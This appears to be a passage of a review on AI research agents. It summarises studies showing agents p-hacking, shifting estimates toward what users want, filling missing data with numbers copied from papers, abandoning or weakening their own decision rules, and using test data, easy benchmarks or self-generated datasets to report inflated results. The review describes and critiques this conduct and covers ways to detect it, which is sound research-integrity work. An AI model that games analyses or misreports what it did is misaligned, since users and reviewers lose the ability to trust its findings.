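The last column shows how little a reader learns from hearing that the agent found something significant. Even if an agent always reported a significant finding when the programme worked, the likelihood ratio could not exceed 1 divided by the share in the middle column. GPT-6-Luna reached that limit. It reported a significant finding in all 99 datasets where the programme had a real effect on employment and in 97 of 99 where it had no effect, a ratio of about 1.02. A test of employment fixed in advance detected the smaller of two real effects 79% of the time, a ratio of about 16.

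Luna must have searched widely to produce as many false alarms as it did. Testing each outcome once at each follow-up makes 18 tests, and 18 independent tests would produce a false alarm in only 60% of datasets. The remaining false alarms must have come from subgroups and other analysis choices. In the reports where the other three agents corrected for multiple testing, the median number of tests they counted ranged from 312 to 378.

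Each analysis was sound on its own. On new datasets without effects, Luna's finished programs gave significant results 4% to 6% of the time, as valid tests should. The error came from choosing the program after seeing which one gave a significant result, so a reviewer who reads only the final program cannot detect it.

Gunsilius and colleagues detect the selection by running the agent again. They draw many smaller samples from the original data and apply the agent's chosen analysis to each. They then divide the samples into those in which its p-value is at least as low as the original one, u, and those in which it is higher. A fresh copy of the agent analyses samples from both groups, without knowing what the first copy chose. If it picks the same analysis in a share a₁ of the favourable samples and a share a₀ of the others, then

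corrected p = u × a₁ / (u × a₁ + (1 − u) × a₀)

If the results do not influence the agent's choice of analysis, a₁ equals a₀ and the corrected p-value stays at u. If the agent picks the analysis only when its result looks good, a₀ is zero and the corrected p-value is 1.

They tried this on a famous study by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger, which compared employment at fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. They asked Luna for the most statistically compelling finding it could justify. Luna reported that the wage increase had raised employment by about three workers per restaurant (p = 0.025). Fresh copies chose the same analysis in 12.6% of the favourable samples and 7.2% of the others, and accounting for this difference raises the p-value to 0.043. The copies were at least twice as likely to choose a given way of counting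 employees when it gave the lowest p-value. A second model that reviewed the methods of these analyses still judged 98.5% of them sound.

The correction multiplied the p-value by 1.7 here, compared with a median of 19 in the simulated trial. The restaurant task fixed the question, the research design and, in broad terms, the outcome, so the agent could choose only how to count employees, which restaurants to include and what to control for. In the trial it could also choose what the finding was about. In this comparison, the randomised experiment with an open question left more room for false positives than the observational study with a narrow one.

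In the simulated trial, the correction reduced Luna's false-positive rate from 98% to 5% but required 640 extra runs for each analysis. It also missed more real effects than a test fixed in advance. With 240 extra runs per analysis, it detected the smaller effect in 49% of datasets, compared with 79% for the fixed test. When the question is known beforehand, preregistration needs fewer runs and has more statistical power.

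### Requests to show a particular result

A user may want a specific answer, not just a significant one. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested whether telling an agent which answer the user wants changes its estimate. They simulated five years of prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which went through a merger, so they knew the true effect. The merger gradually raised prices by 7% to 10% in three of the six departments and had no effect in the other three. Across all six departments, the average increase at the end was about 4.2%. A sound analysis that averages over the whole period after the merger gives about 2%, because the increases took months to build up.

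Fourteen models analysed the data under three prompts, most of them 30 times per prompt. In the neutral prompt, the user asked whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. In the second, the user wanted to show that they do, and in the third, that they do not. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 gave much lower estimates when the user wanted to show no increase than under the neutral prompt. These models were also among the most accurate under the neutral prompt, and Allen and Peterson conclude that there is a trade-off between accuracy and stability.

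The evidence for a general trade-off is much weaker than the evidence that these four models shifted. It consists of scatterplots and trend lines, with no correlation coefficient or statistical test. The 14 models come from only four companies, so they are not independent cases. A second dataset, about shops, showed the same pattern, but it was the hospital data with new labels and prices multiplied by 100. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on the hospital setting, but it could still depend on something peculiar to this dataset.

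The measure of stability also favours inaccurate models, because it divides the drop in a model's estimate by its neutral estimate. Suppose a weak model wrongly estimates a 15% increase and lowers this to 12% under pressure, while a better one goes from 2% to zero. The weak model's estimate drops by three percentage points and the better model's by only two, but the weak model scores as more stable because it lost a fifth of its estimate and the better one lost all of it. A model that never found any effect would appear perfectly stable.

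The accuracy measure has a similar flaw. It averages a model's errors over the six departments, using the overall estimate for each department if the model gave no separate ones. A sound overall estimate of 1.8% is then off by about 4.2 percentage points on average, and so is an answer of zero, because 1.8% is closer to the truth in the three departments with increases and further from it by the same amount in the three without. The study shows that several of the best models of late 2025 moved their estimates towards what the user wanted. It remains unclear whether better models do this more than worse ones.

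Pressure occasionally led to better methods. Very few models accounted for the gradual build-up of the price increases. Those that did were mostly leading models whose user wanted to show an increase. Allowing for the delay makes the increase look larger, so these models may have chosen the right method because it favored the result the user wanted.

### Reproducing results without the data

An agent that knows the desired answer can also skip the analysis. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, built SocSci-Repro-Bench from the data and code behind 54 published papers. Claude Code (Opus 4.6) and Codex (GPT-5.3-Codex) had to answer 221 questions by rerunning the analyses. For ten questions, the necessary data were missing, and the correct answer was to report that.

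In one condition, the agents also received the published paper. In another, they received the paper and a prompt to explore defensible alternatives and select the results closest to the published ones. The table shows the share of correct answers to the ten unanswerable questions over three runs.

| Condition | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Data and code only | 100% | 100% |
| Published paper added | 63% | 90% |
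| Published paper and nudge | 70% | 60% |

Alizadeh and colleagues report that the nudge lowered Claude's accuracy from 100% to 70%, but that comparison also includes the effect of adding the paper. The paper alone misled Claude, and adding the nudge made little difference (19 of 30 answers were correct without it and 21 with it). The nudge did seem to matter for Codex, whose correct answers fell from 27 to 18. These are repeated runs of only ten questions, so the exact rates are uncertain.

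When the agents went wrong, they made up for the missing data with numbers from the paper. This kind of reproduction would succeed whether or not the data supported the published result. The agents could recognise the problem, because they had correctly identified the missing data when they had no paper to copy from.

The nudge appeared to help Codex. Its accuracy over all 221 questions was 62% with data and code only, 65% with the paper, and 74% with the paper and the nudge. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that the pressure made Codex persist through errors in the code. But they had kept answerable questions only if the code exactly reproduced the published result, so copying from the paper would also give the right answer. The benchmark therefore cannot show what the agents would do if their own results contradicted the paper, which is the situation the nudge was meant to exploit. In *Do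 AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), a similar instruction changed Claude Code's verdicts on a hypothesis but hardly changed its estimates.

### Obedience or a failure to understand

One explanation is that the agents know what a test requires but put the user's wishes first. Agents that refuse an open request for significance can evidently recognise p-hacking when the request is explicit. In the restaurant task, Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined to lead with its most striking result, explaining that it had looked at about 30 results and that reporting the lowest p-value among them would make the evidence seem stronger than it was. Its choice of analysis barely depended on the p-value, even after the researchers disguised the data to make it less likely to recognise the study.

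In the simulated trial, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol corrected nearly all their significant findings for multiple testing somewhere in their reports. But none of the four agents submitted the corrected p-value as the finding's p-value, and only 7% to 25% of the reports on significant findings gave it in their opening. An agent that works out the correction but leads with the uncorrected figure is almost certainly aware of the problem. It may have concluded that a user who asks for a compelling finding wants the impressive number first and the caveats later.

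If so, the agents do not obey every cue. Gunsilius and colleagues had GPT-6-Luna write for a think tank that favoured immigration and wanted the most compelling finding on immigration and support for welfare. Luna tried six survey questions, got a negative estimate for each, and reported the clearest one, even though it was unwelcome to the client. It gave the same analysis in 13 of 20 repeated runs, and in 11 of 20 when the client opposed immigration. Political personas had steered the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 towards opposite results but had no such effect on Luna or Sonnet 5.5. Both newer models resisted pressure to find an effect in a particular direction, but gave in to a request for a striking result in the simulated trial.

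The other explanation is that the agents have learned which requests sound improper without fully grasping why the procedure is wrong. Choosing the largest of many estimates inflates it by the same amount whether the request is worded as a search for significance or as a report on uncertainty. An agent that understood this would object to both requests, or would comply with the second by reporting the full range. In Asher and colleagues' experiment, the agents' behavior depended on the wording. Luna's records from the think-tank task show a similar inconsistency. Luna described its look at the other survey questions as a "breadth check", then chose its outcome because that one had the clearest negative estimate.

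The corrections for multiple testing also reveal a gap in understanding, because they cover only the tests the agent happened to run. In the restaurant task, GPT-6.1-Sol counted the 26 specifications it had run and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. But an agent that stops or changes course depending on what it sees would have run different tests if the data had been different. When the researchers randomly reassigned the restaurants' treatment status 200 times, Sol's count ranged from 12 to 1,252. Correcting only for the tests one ran is a common human mistake too, so it shows incomplete understanding rather than none.

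Agents also fail when nobody wants a particular result, and obedience cannot explain those failures. *Fisher-R1* (2026) describes a cancer genomics task in which GPT-5.4 was asked to test a hypothesis, not to confirm it. The agent noticed outliers in the data, ran an ordinary linear regression anyway and reported a false discovery. This resembles the case of the agents that noticed a flaw in their simulator and still reported a number that depended on it.

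The two explanations predict different behaviour when there is no user to please. Suppose an agent read the full record of another agent's search and had to judge the strength of the evidence. An obedient agent that understood testing should discount the reported p-value however the record described the search. One that had only learned to recognise suspicious requests should discount it if the record mentioned p-hacking, but accept it if the record called the search an exploration of uncertainty. None of these studies ran that comparison. For the newest Claude models and GPT-6.1-Sol, obedience is the more plausible explanation of the misleading headlines, because the models supplied corrections themselves. There is more reason to doubt that the agents in Asher and colleagues' study understood what they were refusing, because their refusals depended on how the prompt described the search.

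## Many AI analysts testing one hypothesis on the same data

When only one analyst has reported on a dataset, readers cannot tell how much the answer depends on that analyst. Many-analyst studies measure this by having separate teams independently test the same hypothesis on the same data. Such a study takes months or years to coordinate with human teams but only hours with AI agents. Researchers can also change the agents' instructions to see how the conclusions change.

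### What 73 human teams concluded

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked 73 research teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The data came from an international survey with six questions about what governments should do about jobs, health care, pensions, unemployment support, housing and income differences. Each team chose its own countries, survey years, measures of immigration and statistical methods, and submitted a plan before running its models. All the researchers became co-authors whatever they found, which removed one incentive to look for a striking result.

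The 71 teams with numerical results ran 1,253 models. A little over half of the estimates did not differ significantly from zero, a quarter were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, and 17% were significantly positive. Some teams drew separate conclusions about the number of immigrants in a country (the stock) and the change in that number (the flow), so there were 89 conclusions in all. Teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and judged that it could not be tested with the data in 12.

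Breznau and colleagues recorded 107 choices that at least three teams had made, such as which countries to include or which type of regression to use, but these choices explained less than 5% of the variance in the teams' estimates. The share of a team's results that supported its conclusion explained only about a third of the variation in conclusions, so teams with similar results often interpreted them differently.

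*A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* (Engzell, 2023) objects that the teams tested more than one hypothesis. Immigration might reduce support for unemployment benefits but not for pensions, and the number of immigrants already in a country might have a different effect from the rate of new arrivals. Engzell adds that much of the variation was between models run by the same team. *Reply to Engzell* (Breznau and Rinke, 2023) puts the variance between teams at 11.2% of the total, which leaves almost 89% within teams. That supports Engzell on the estimates, but the teams still disagreed in their conclusions, which are what most readers remember. Breznau and Rinke concede that nobody yet knows how much of the disagreement a more precise hypothesis would remove.

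### The same task for two agents

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave the task to Claude Code, running on Opus 4.7, and Codex, running on GPT-5.5. Each agent did the task 20 times with no memory of earlier runs. In each run, it had to write a plan without analysing any data, carry it out, and choose one of three verdicts: support, lack of support, or not testable. The researchers compared the results with those of 20 randomly chosen human teams.

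They display the estimates as specification curves. A specification curve plots the estimate from each specification, ordered from lowest to highest, with its confidence interval. Many also mark the choices behind each estimate, so readers can see which choices go with high or low results. The table summarises the three curves.

| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models planned (average) | 9.8 | 20.3 | 18.6 |
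| Models run (average) | 17.1 | 52.9 | 17.9 |
| Significantly negative | 22% | 19% | 23% |
| Not significant | 59% | 77% | 61% |
| Significantly positive | 19% | 4% | 16% |

Claude Code ran about three times as many models as Codex, and as many as 107 in one run. Three Codex runs stopped after two models. Claude Code also ran 2.6 times as many models as planned, if the planned number is taken to be the number of outcomes multiplied by the number of immigration measures. The excess could be a sign of searching, but much of it may have been planned, because that count leaves out any robustness checks in the plan, and 90% of Claude Code's plans included a check that drops one country at a time.

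The number of models is also a poor measure of diversity. Codex matched the human teams in how many models it ran, but its models were much more alike. For a typical pair of Codex models, 70% of the choices that appeared in either model appeared in both, compared with about 45% for human models and about the same for Claude Code.

These comparisons rely on software that extracted the choices from the agents' code and reports, and the software made mistakes. It recorded support for the hypothesis in 61% of Claude Code's models, but when the researchers coded the runs by hand, they found support in only two, which cannot have contributed more than about 20% of the models. The verdicts below are the hand-coded ones.

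### Design, decision rule and verdict

An earlier draft of *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science* divides an analysis into three layers. The design layer covers the choices of data, measures and statistical methods that produce the estimates. The decision-rule layer turns estimates into an answer, for example by counting the hypothesis as supported if at least four of the six outcomes show a significant negative effect. The verdict layer applies that rule to the actual results. The later version merges the last two layers, but keeping them separate helps show where an analysis went wrong. An analyst can choose sound models and then adopt a rule that almost any result would satisfy, or adopt a strict rule and then ignore it.

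Different designs can be useful because they show how much the answer depends on the method. Freedom in the other two layers is harder to defend. If an analyst chooses the rule after seeing 50 estimates, some rule will probably favour the hypothesis even if it is false.

The agents' instructions listed what a plan had to contain, including the sensitivity analyses, but did not require a decision rule. Claude Code included an explicit one in 11 of its 20 plans, and Codex in none of its plans. Claude Code's result is some of the better evidence that an agent will limit its own freedom without being told to.

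### A stated belief and an instruction to select

Alizadeh and colleagues then tested two changes to the prompt. In one, they told the agent it was a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy and who therefore favoured tougher immigration laws. In the other, they told it to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best matched the hypothesis. The table shows in how many of the 20 runs the agent concluded that the hypothesis was supported.

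| Prompt | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 | 3 |
| Stated belief | 5 | 4 |
| Instruction to select | 18 | 5 |

The stated belief barely changed the average estimate for either agent (−0.008 standard deviations before and −0.007 after). Human teams that opposed immigration averaged −0.013, compared with −0.001 for neutral teams. The verdicts hardly changed either. A rise from 2 to 5 runs out of 20 could easily be chance (p = 0.41), but with only 20 runs per condition, a real increase from 10% to 30% would usually go undetected.

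The neutral condition was also slightly biased, because the prompt included an earlier study's finding of no general effect and described it as provisional evidence against the hypothesis. This may be why some of the runs found no support.

The instruction to select had a far larger effect on Claude Code, whose supporting verdicts rose from 2 to 18. The share of its estimates that were significantly negative rose only from 19% to 26%, a change within the margin of error. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the bias is in interpretation, not estimation. This is possible partly because each run includes many models. A run with about 53 models, about a fifth of them significantly negative, already contains around ten results that favour the hypothesis, and an agent told to find support can pick from these without changing any estimates.

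A supporting verdict from Claude Code under this instruction is therefore almost no evidence for the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is false, these runs imply that the verdict's likelihood ratio is at most 1/0.9, or about 1.1. Codex's verdicts changed little. However, an older version of Codex gave more wrong answers in the reproduction benchmark when told to select results close to the published ones, so this result doesn't show that Codex is safer in general.

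### Missing rules and broken rules

Alizadeh and colleagues read Claude Code's plans and conclusions to find out how it had reached its new verdicts. They found that it usually left out the decision rule instead of loosening it. Under the instruction to select, 12 of the 20 plans had no explicit rule, and at least 10 of those 12 runs declared support for the hypothesis. Only three runs relaxed a standard.

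Run 10 shows how an agent can get around a decision rule by writing a weaker one. Each of the three prompts had its own run 10, so these are independent attempts at the same task. In the neutral condition, the plan required significant results for at least four of the six outcomes and in three of ten sensitivity checks. In the condition with the stated belief, the plan required only that a composite of the outcomes be significant and that four of the six separate estimates have the predicted sign. The composite had a p-value of exactly 0.050, and the agent declared support. This result would have failed the rule in the neutral plan.

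The condition on signs made the weaker rule only slightly harder to meet. If immigration had no effect and the six outcomes were unrelated, at least four of the six estimates would be negative 34% of the time. Since the composite combines the same six answers, a significantly negative composite would usually come with several negative estimates anyway. But the agent fixed this rule before it saw any results, and anyone who reads the plan can judge how demanding it was.

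Under the instruction to select, the agent in run 10 departed from its own plan, which made the composite the main test. The composite was not significant. The agent wrote that "the conclusion is sensitive to the choice of summary statistic" and then based its verdict on a looser count of outcomes. In run 6, the agent announced "the decision rule I commit to here" only in its conclusion. By then it already knew that 16 of its 18 main estimates had the predicted sign, so it could choose a rule that the results were sure to pass.

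Missing rules do not fully explain the change in verdicts, though. At most 12 of the 18 supporting verdicts came from runs without a rule in the plan, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule also ended in a verdict of support. In the neutral condition, none of the 11 runs with a rule ended that way. The number of plans with a rule fell only from 11 to 8, which could be chance. Codex never stated a rule in the neutral condition, yet it declared support only three times.

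The change is clearer in the conclusions. Claude Code quoted a rule from its plan in 10 of 20 conclusions under the neutral prompt, but in only 2 under the instruction to select (p = 0.01). The instruction seems to have led the agent to stop both writing rules and applying them. This fits the view that agents may know what a test requires but put the user's wishes first. The standard prompt also told agents not to tune their results. If that sentence remained, Claude Code had two conflicting instructions and mostly followed the one that asked for support.

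### Nearly 5,000 audited analyses

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) studied the same problem with more data and a more precise question. They specified the estimand, the exact quantity an analysis should estimate, so that agents could not disagree simply because they measured different things. The agents used three datasets to test whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players, whether AI assistance makes programmers slower, and whether people who watch more television news have policy views that better match their stated ideology. Four models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3, produced 4,946 analyses under five personas.

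A separate agent running on Sonnet 4.5 read the whole trace of each analysis and excluded runs that had invented results, estimated the wrong quantity or left out the uncertainty. That left 3,303 runs (67%).

| Persona | Instruction | Excluded by the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | The hypothesis is probably false | 21% |
| Neutral | None | 23% |
| Confident | The hypothesis is true | 22% |
| Confirmation-seeking | Search for the most favourable defensible analysis | 53% |
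| Strongly confirmation-seeking | The same, by any means, without mentioning the exercise | 57% |

The audit caught many of the runs in which the agent searched across specifications. Excluded runs were much more likely than the rest to have tried many specifications and to have overstated their findings. For Sonnet 4.5, the exclusion rate rose from 5% with the neutral persona to 48% with the strongest one. An auditor with the trace can see what else the agent tried, unlike a reviewer who sees only the finished program.

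Even so, the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 percentage points higher with the strongest persona than with the sceptical one for television news, and 66 points higher for programming. The audit narrowed these gaps but did not close them. Estimates from the television analyses that passed the audit still ranged from negative to positive, depending on the control variables, the type of regression and how the agent combined survey years.

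The largest gap came from the programming data, even though they are from a randomised trial. A small change in an estimate can reverse a verdict if the result is near the threshold. The confirmation-seeking prompts also told agents to use one-sided tests, which count only effects in the predicted direction. If the estimate is in that direction, switching from a two-sided to a one-sided test turns a p-value of 0.08 into 0.04 without changing the estimate.

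The sceptical and confident personas differed only modestly. This agrees with the immigration study, in which a stated belief also had much less effect than an instruction to select. The confirmation-seeking prompts went well beyond a persona. They replaced the standard prompt with detailed directions for p-hacking and presented the exercise as a stress test. The gaps therefore mainly show how far agents will follow such directions, and are little evidence of how much agents with different opinions would disagree.

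The audit also had weaknesses. The auditor ran on the same model as some of the analysts, and it did not reliably detect when a run had mixed up the direction of the effect. This happened in fewer than 1% of runs, and Bertran and colleagues corrected those verdicts with a simple program.

### Disagreement about the answer or the question

Analysts can reach different results because the data leave the answer uncertain, or because they answered different questions. One way to distinguish these cases is to check whether both results could be true at once. If immigration reduces support for unemployment benefits but not for pensions, an analyst who studied unemployment benefits and one who studied pensions could report different results and both be right.

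In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude Code agents test six hypotheses about ten years of trading in a large American stock fund. One hypothesis was about whether trading volume had grown, and the middle half of the agents' estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. Whether an agent measured volume in dollars or in shares explained 95% of the variance. Among agents that used the same measure, the middle half spanned at most 0.25 points. The hypothesis did not specify which measure to use, and both groups could be right, because a rising share price can increase dollar volume even if the number of shares traded does not grow.

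Market efficiency was less simple. In an efficient market, past returns do not predict the next return, so the correlation between successive returns should be zero. Some agents tracked the correlation itself, and others tracked its distance from zero. If the correlation changes from −0.1 to −0.2, the first measure falls and the second rises, and only the second shows directly that the market has become less efficient. The two groups' typical estimates had opposite signs. Gao and Xiao count both measures as defensible, but a critic could reasonably call the first one a mistake. No single choice explained more than 17% of the variance for this hypothesis, so having all the agents use the same definition would not have produced agreement.

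Honest uncertainty is the disagreement that remains once the question is fixed and unsuitable methods are excluded. The television-news estimates come closer to this, because the agents were all estimating the same quantity and the data do not show which control variables make heavy and light viewers comparable. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that even the same model can reach different conclusions when it is run repeatedly with one prompt on the same data, though the models in that study wrote their code in one attempt and could not revise it.

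Agreement among agents needs the same scrutiny. Gao and Xiao had agents review one another's reports, which barely reduced the spread in their results. The spread shrank sharply when the agents instead saw the five top-rated reports, largely because they copied the methods in those reports. Agents that copy a method will agree whether it is right or wrong, so their agreement adds almost no evidence that it is right.

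### Reporting every result

Bertran and colleagues propose that anyone who publishes an agent's analysis should show the whole distribution of results and disclose the exact prompts. This would expose the simplest abuse, running an agent 50 times and publishing the best result. Showing the distribution can also strengthen a finding. When they gave agents the documented method of one human team from the original study of referees, the new estimates clustered around the team's own, so the details missing from the team's documentation hardly mattered.

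However, the share of specifications that support a hypothesis is not the probability that it is true, and an agent can change that share without learning anything. Suppose that five of ten specifications support a claim. Adding 20 trivial variations of one supportive specification raises the share from 50% to 83%. This matters in practice because, according to the automated coding, about a third of Claude Code's models in the immigration study had an exact duplicate. Pooling also hides differences between questions. A single curve for trading volume would suggest great uncertainty about one quantity, when the agents actually measured two quantities quite precisely.

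Gao and Xiao propose deciding which specifications are valid before anyone sees an estimate. One agent lists the possible choices in a published study, a second removes the invalid ones and selects the appropriate significance test, a third runs all the remaining specifications, and a fourth checks the code. They applied this to ten management, finance and economics papers, at a cost of tens of dollars each. The share of valid specifications in which a published result kept its direction and stayed significant ranged from 0% to 78%. In three papers, the second agent had rejected the choice behind the headline result. These figures depend heavily on that agent's judgment of which choices are valid.

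Agents may also share blind spots that no number of runs will reveal. In the trading study, they did not try some of the methods that human teams used. In the immigration study, 32 of the 174 recorded choices appeared in models built by humans but in none built by either agent.

Even a complete set of estimates does not determine the verdict. Claude Code's curves looked much the same under the neutral prompt and the instruction to select, but its verdicts went from mostly negative to almost entirely positive. A reader would need both the curves and the verdicts to see that the conclusions had changed with little change in the evidence. To tie the verdict to the estimates, someone has to preregister the decision rule and then check that the agent applied it.

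## Baselines, benchmarks and test data in automated machine-learning papers

In the immigration study, every agent received the same data and tested the same hypothesis. An agent that writes a machine-learning paper may also decide which datasets to try its method on, which score to report and which experiments to describe. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) gave two automated systems controlled versions of these choices. Two larger audits from August 2026 checked newer agents for related faults.

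### An invented task with known answers

Agent Laboratory comes from the chip company AMD and Johns Hopkins University, and The AI Scientist v2 comes from the Japanese company Sakana AI. Both can turn a prompt into a finished paper without human help. Luo and colleagues kept the default models, except that they used OpenAI's o3-mini to write The AI Scientist's code because Anthropic had retired the original model. The results therefore apply to systems from 2025.

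The systems had to train a model that accepts or rejects rows of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule, for example that a row must have exactly three triangles and its fourth shape must be red. Luo and colleagues invented the task so that no language model could have been trained on its data. They also controlled how hard each dataset was and how many of its labels were wrong. Each dataset had training data, validation data for comparing versions of a model, and held-out test data for a single final score.

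### Choosing benchmarks

For the first experiment, Luo and colleagues made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty and asked each system to pick four. They gave the datasets random five-letter names to hide their difficulty and changed their order with every run. The only clue was the best previous score on each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones. A control condition omitted these scores. If a system picks easy datasets only when it can see the scores, it must be using them to choose.

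When the AI Scientist could see the scores, 47% of the datasets it chose came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when it could not. An even spread would be 20%. These figures come from the 350 and 308 research plans, out of 1,000 in each condition, that named their datasets.

The prompt is partly to blame, because it told the systems to justify their choice by how the datasets "align with your algorithm's strengths". The AI Scientist also chose its datasets before it had any results, so it cannot have picked them because its method did well on them. But the stated aim was a method that generalises across sequence lengths, vocabularies and rules of different complexity. On an easy dataset, a mediocre method scores nearly as well as a good one, so a high score is weak evidence of generalisation.

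Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty. It took the first four datasets on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, and in 80% when the previous scores were missing. The list was in random order, so the selection was effectively random and did no harm here. Real lists are often ordered, for example by popularity or age, and the same habit would then bias the selection.

### Scores above the ceiling

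To look for data leakage, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. No rule can predict random flips, so even a model that had learned the hidden rule would score only about 80% or 70%. A score well above that would show that something had gone wrong, for example that the model had been trained on the test answers and had memorised the flipped labels.

Agent Laboratory exceeded the ceiling in one of 20 runs, reporting 71% when the limit was 70%. The AI Scientist exceeded it in five of 20, reporting 100% three times, 97.5% once and 80.3% once. The code showed that neither system had trained on the test data. Instead, they had used only part of the supplied dataset or generated a new one, and the finished papers did not always disclose this. According to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026), some reports apparently stated that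 the analysis had used the original dataset.

The prompt set the previous best score exactly at the ceiling and asked the systems to "demonstrate improvements" over it, which gave them a reason to look for a workaround. No sound method could beat that score on the full test set except by luck, so an honest paper would have had to report that the new method failed to beat the old one. Like the simulated employment trial, with its requests for a compelling finding, the experiment shows how agents behave when the user wants a success that the data cannot support.

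Comparing scores with the ceiling also misses many faults. In one run, Agent Laboratory generated its own dataset and reported 66%, below the limit of 70%, so only an inspection of the code revealed the substitution. Leakage can also go undetected when a model is weak. A model that would score 70% without leakage scores 80% if it has memorised a third of the test set, and 80% is exactly the ceiling for 20% noise. Seven of Agent Laboratory's 20 models scored below 54%, when guessing would give 50%, so a good deal of leakage could have gone unnoticed in those runs.

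### Did the systems look at the test data?

Published accounts of this experiment conflict. In a December 2025 talk, *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, Kasirzadeh (2025) said that the systems peek at test data, and the written summary says they do so during training. The first version of the paper, from September 2025, says that neither system peeks, and the later version keeps that sentence.

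The paper is a better source than the talk because it reports the individual runs, while the talk gives no data. Luo and colleagues did not catch either system training on test data. Leakage was rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers had to insert it into projects by hand when they needed examples for a later experiment.

The definition used in the talk may have been wider. According to the paper's discussion of its limitations, leakage can occur whenever information from the evaluation reaches any stage of building or tuning a model. Under that definition, choosing among finished experiments by their test scores, as both systems did, also counts as leakage.

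### Choosing a metric

A researcher can also make a method look better by reporting only the most flattering score. To test for this, Luo and colleagues invented two equally reasonable scores. Shape-weighted accuracy counts a row with three different shapes three times as much as a row with one, and colour-weighted accuracy does the same for colours. To make the scores disagree, the researchers flipped 30% of the test labels either on rows with all four shapes or on rows with all four colours. For a simple reference model, the first change put shape-weighted accuracy 3.4 percentage points below the other score, and the second put colour-weighted accuracy 5.0 points below.

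Agent Laboratory's choice of which score to report depended mainly on which one the prompt named first. When shape-weighted accuracy came first, the system reported only that score in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was the lower of the two. When colour-weighted accuracy came first, the system reported both scores in 17 of 20 runs and only the higher one in the other three. All three were among the ten runs with flipped colour labels, but the difference from the other ten runs could easily be chance (p = 0.21).

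The AI Scientist reported neither score in 16 of 40 runs and used other metrics instead, such as training loss. Luo and colleagues found no sign that it chose them to make its results look better. Still, changing the metric can change what is being tested. Training loss measures how well a model fits examples it has already seen, but the task was about unseen examples.

### Selecting experiments by their test scores

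Both systems run several experiments and then have a language model pick the most promising one to develop or report. If this selector can see test scores, the test data help to choose the method and no longer provide an independent check of it. Luo and colleagues examined the selectors in four steps:

1. The system carried out a full project on data without label errors, and a log recorded the plan, code and scores of every experiment.
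2. The researchers took five experiments from the log whose order from best to worst was the same on the training, validation and test data.
3. They gave the five to the selector and recorded its choice. This was the control condition.
4. They reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation scores now had the worst test score. They changed nothing else and ran the selector again.

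They did this for 20 projects per system, ten times each, which gave 200 choices in each condition. A selector that relied on training and validation scores would choose the same experiments in both conditions.

| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, control | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist, control | The AI Scientist, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
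| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both selectors used the test scores, and The AI Scientist's relied on them heavily. Some of the shift may be defensible, because a poor test result after good validation results is a warning sign, and a careful researcher might set such an experiment aside. But that does not justify picking the experiment with the worst training and validation scores because it has the best test score. The AI Scientist picked that experiment almost half the time, though a researcher should suspect that such a result is luck or a bug.

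The harm depends on the size of the test set. Suppose five methods all have a true accuracy of 80% and their errors are independent. On a test set of 500 examples, the best of the five scores will exceed 80% by about 2.1 percentage points on average. On 10,000 examples, the excess is about 0.5 points. Many claimed improvements in machine learning are no larger than 2.1 points. Swapping the scores showed that the selectors are sensitive to test results, but it did not measure how much the systems' published scores are inflated.

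The scaffold supplied the test scores, so its designers could remove the problem by withholding them until the selector has made its choice. That would protect the result even if the model didn't understand why it shouldn't use the scores. Luo and colleagues did not report a condition in which the selector saw the scores but was told to ignore them, so their experiment shows only how the models behave without such instructions.

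### How a substitution changes the hypothesis

A claim that a method works is always a claim about some kind of data. The AI Scientist reported 100% accuracy on data it had generated itself. This may have been a correct measurement on those data, but it was not evidence about the supplied dataset, on which 100% could not be achieved. The paper then linked the result to a hypothesis that the experiment had not tested. Using only a subset of the supplied data is less serious if the agent draws it at random and says so, because the estimate is noisier but still concerns the same data.

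Weakening the baseline has a similar effect. In the example from the first section, beating a well-tuned standard method raised the probability that an agent's new training method was better from 0.3 to 0.87. Suppose the agent instead leaves the standard method at poor settings. The experiment is then a good test of whether the new method beats a badly tuned one, but few readers want to know that. A better method might pass with probability 0.95, and one that is no better with probability 0.6. The likelihood ratio falls from 16 to about 1.6, and a pass raises the probability only to 0.40.

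These substitutions are hard to notice because the paper's title, claim and dataset name can stay the same even though the experiment has changed.

### Detecting the faults from papers and from logs

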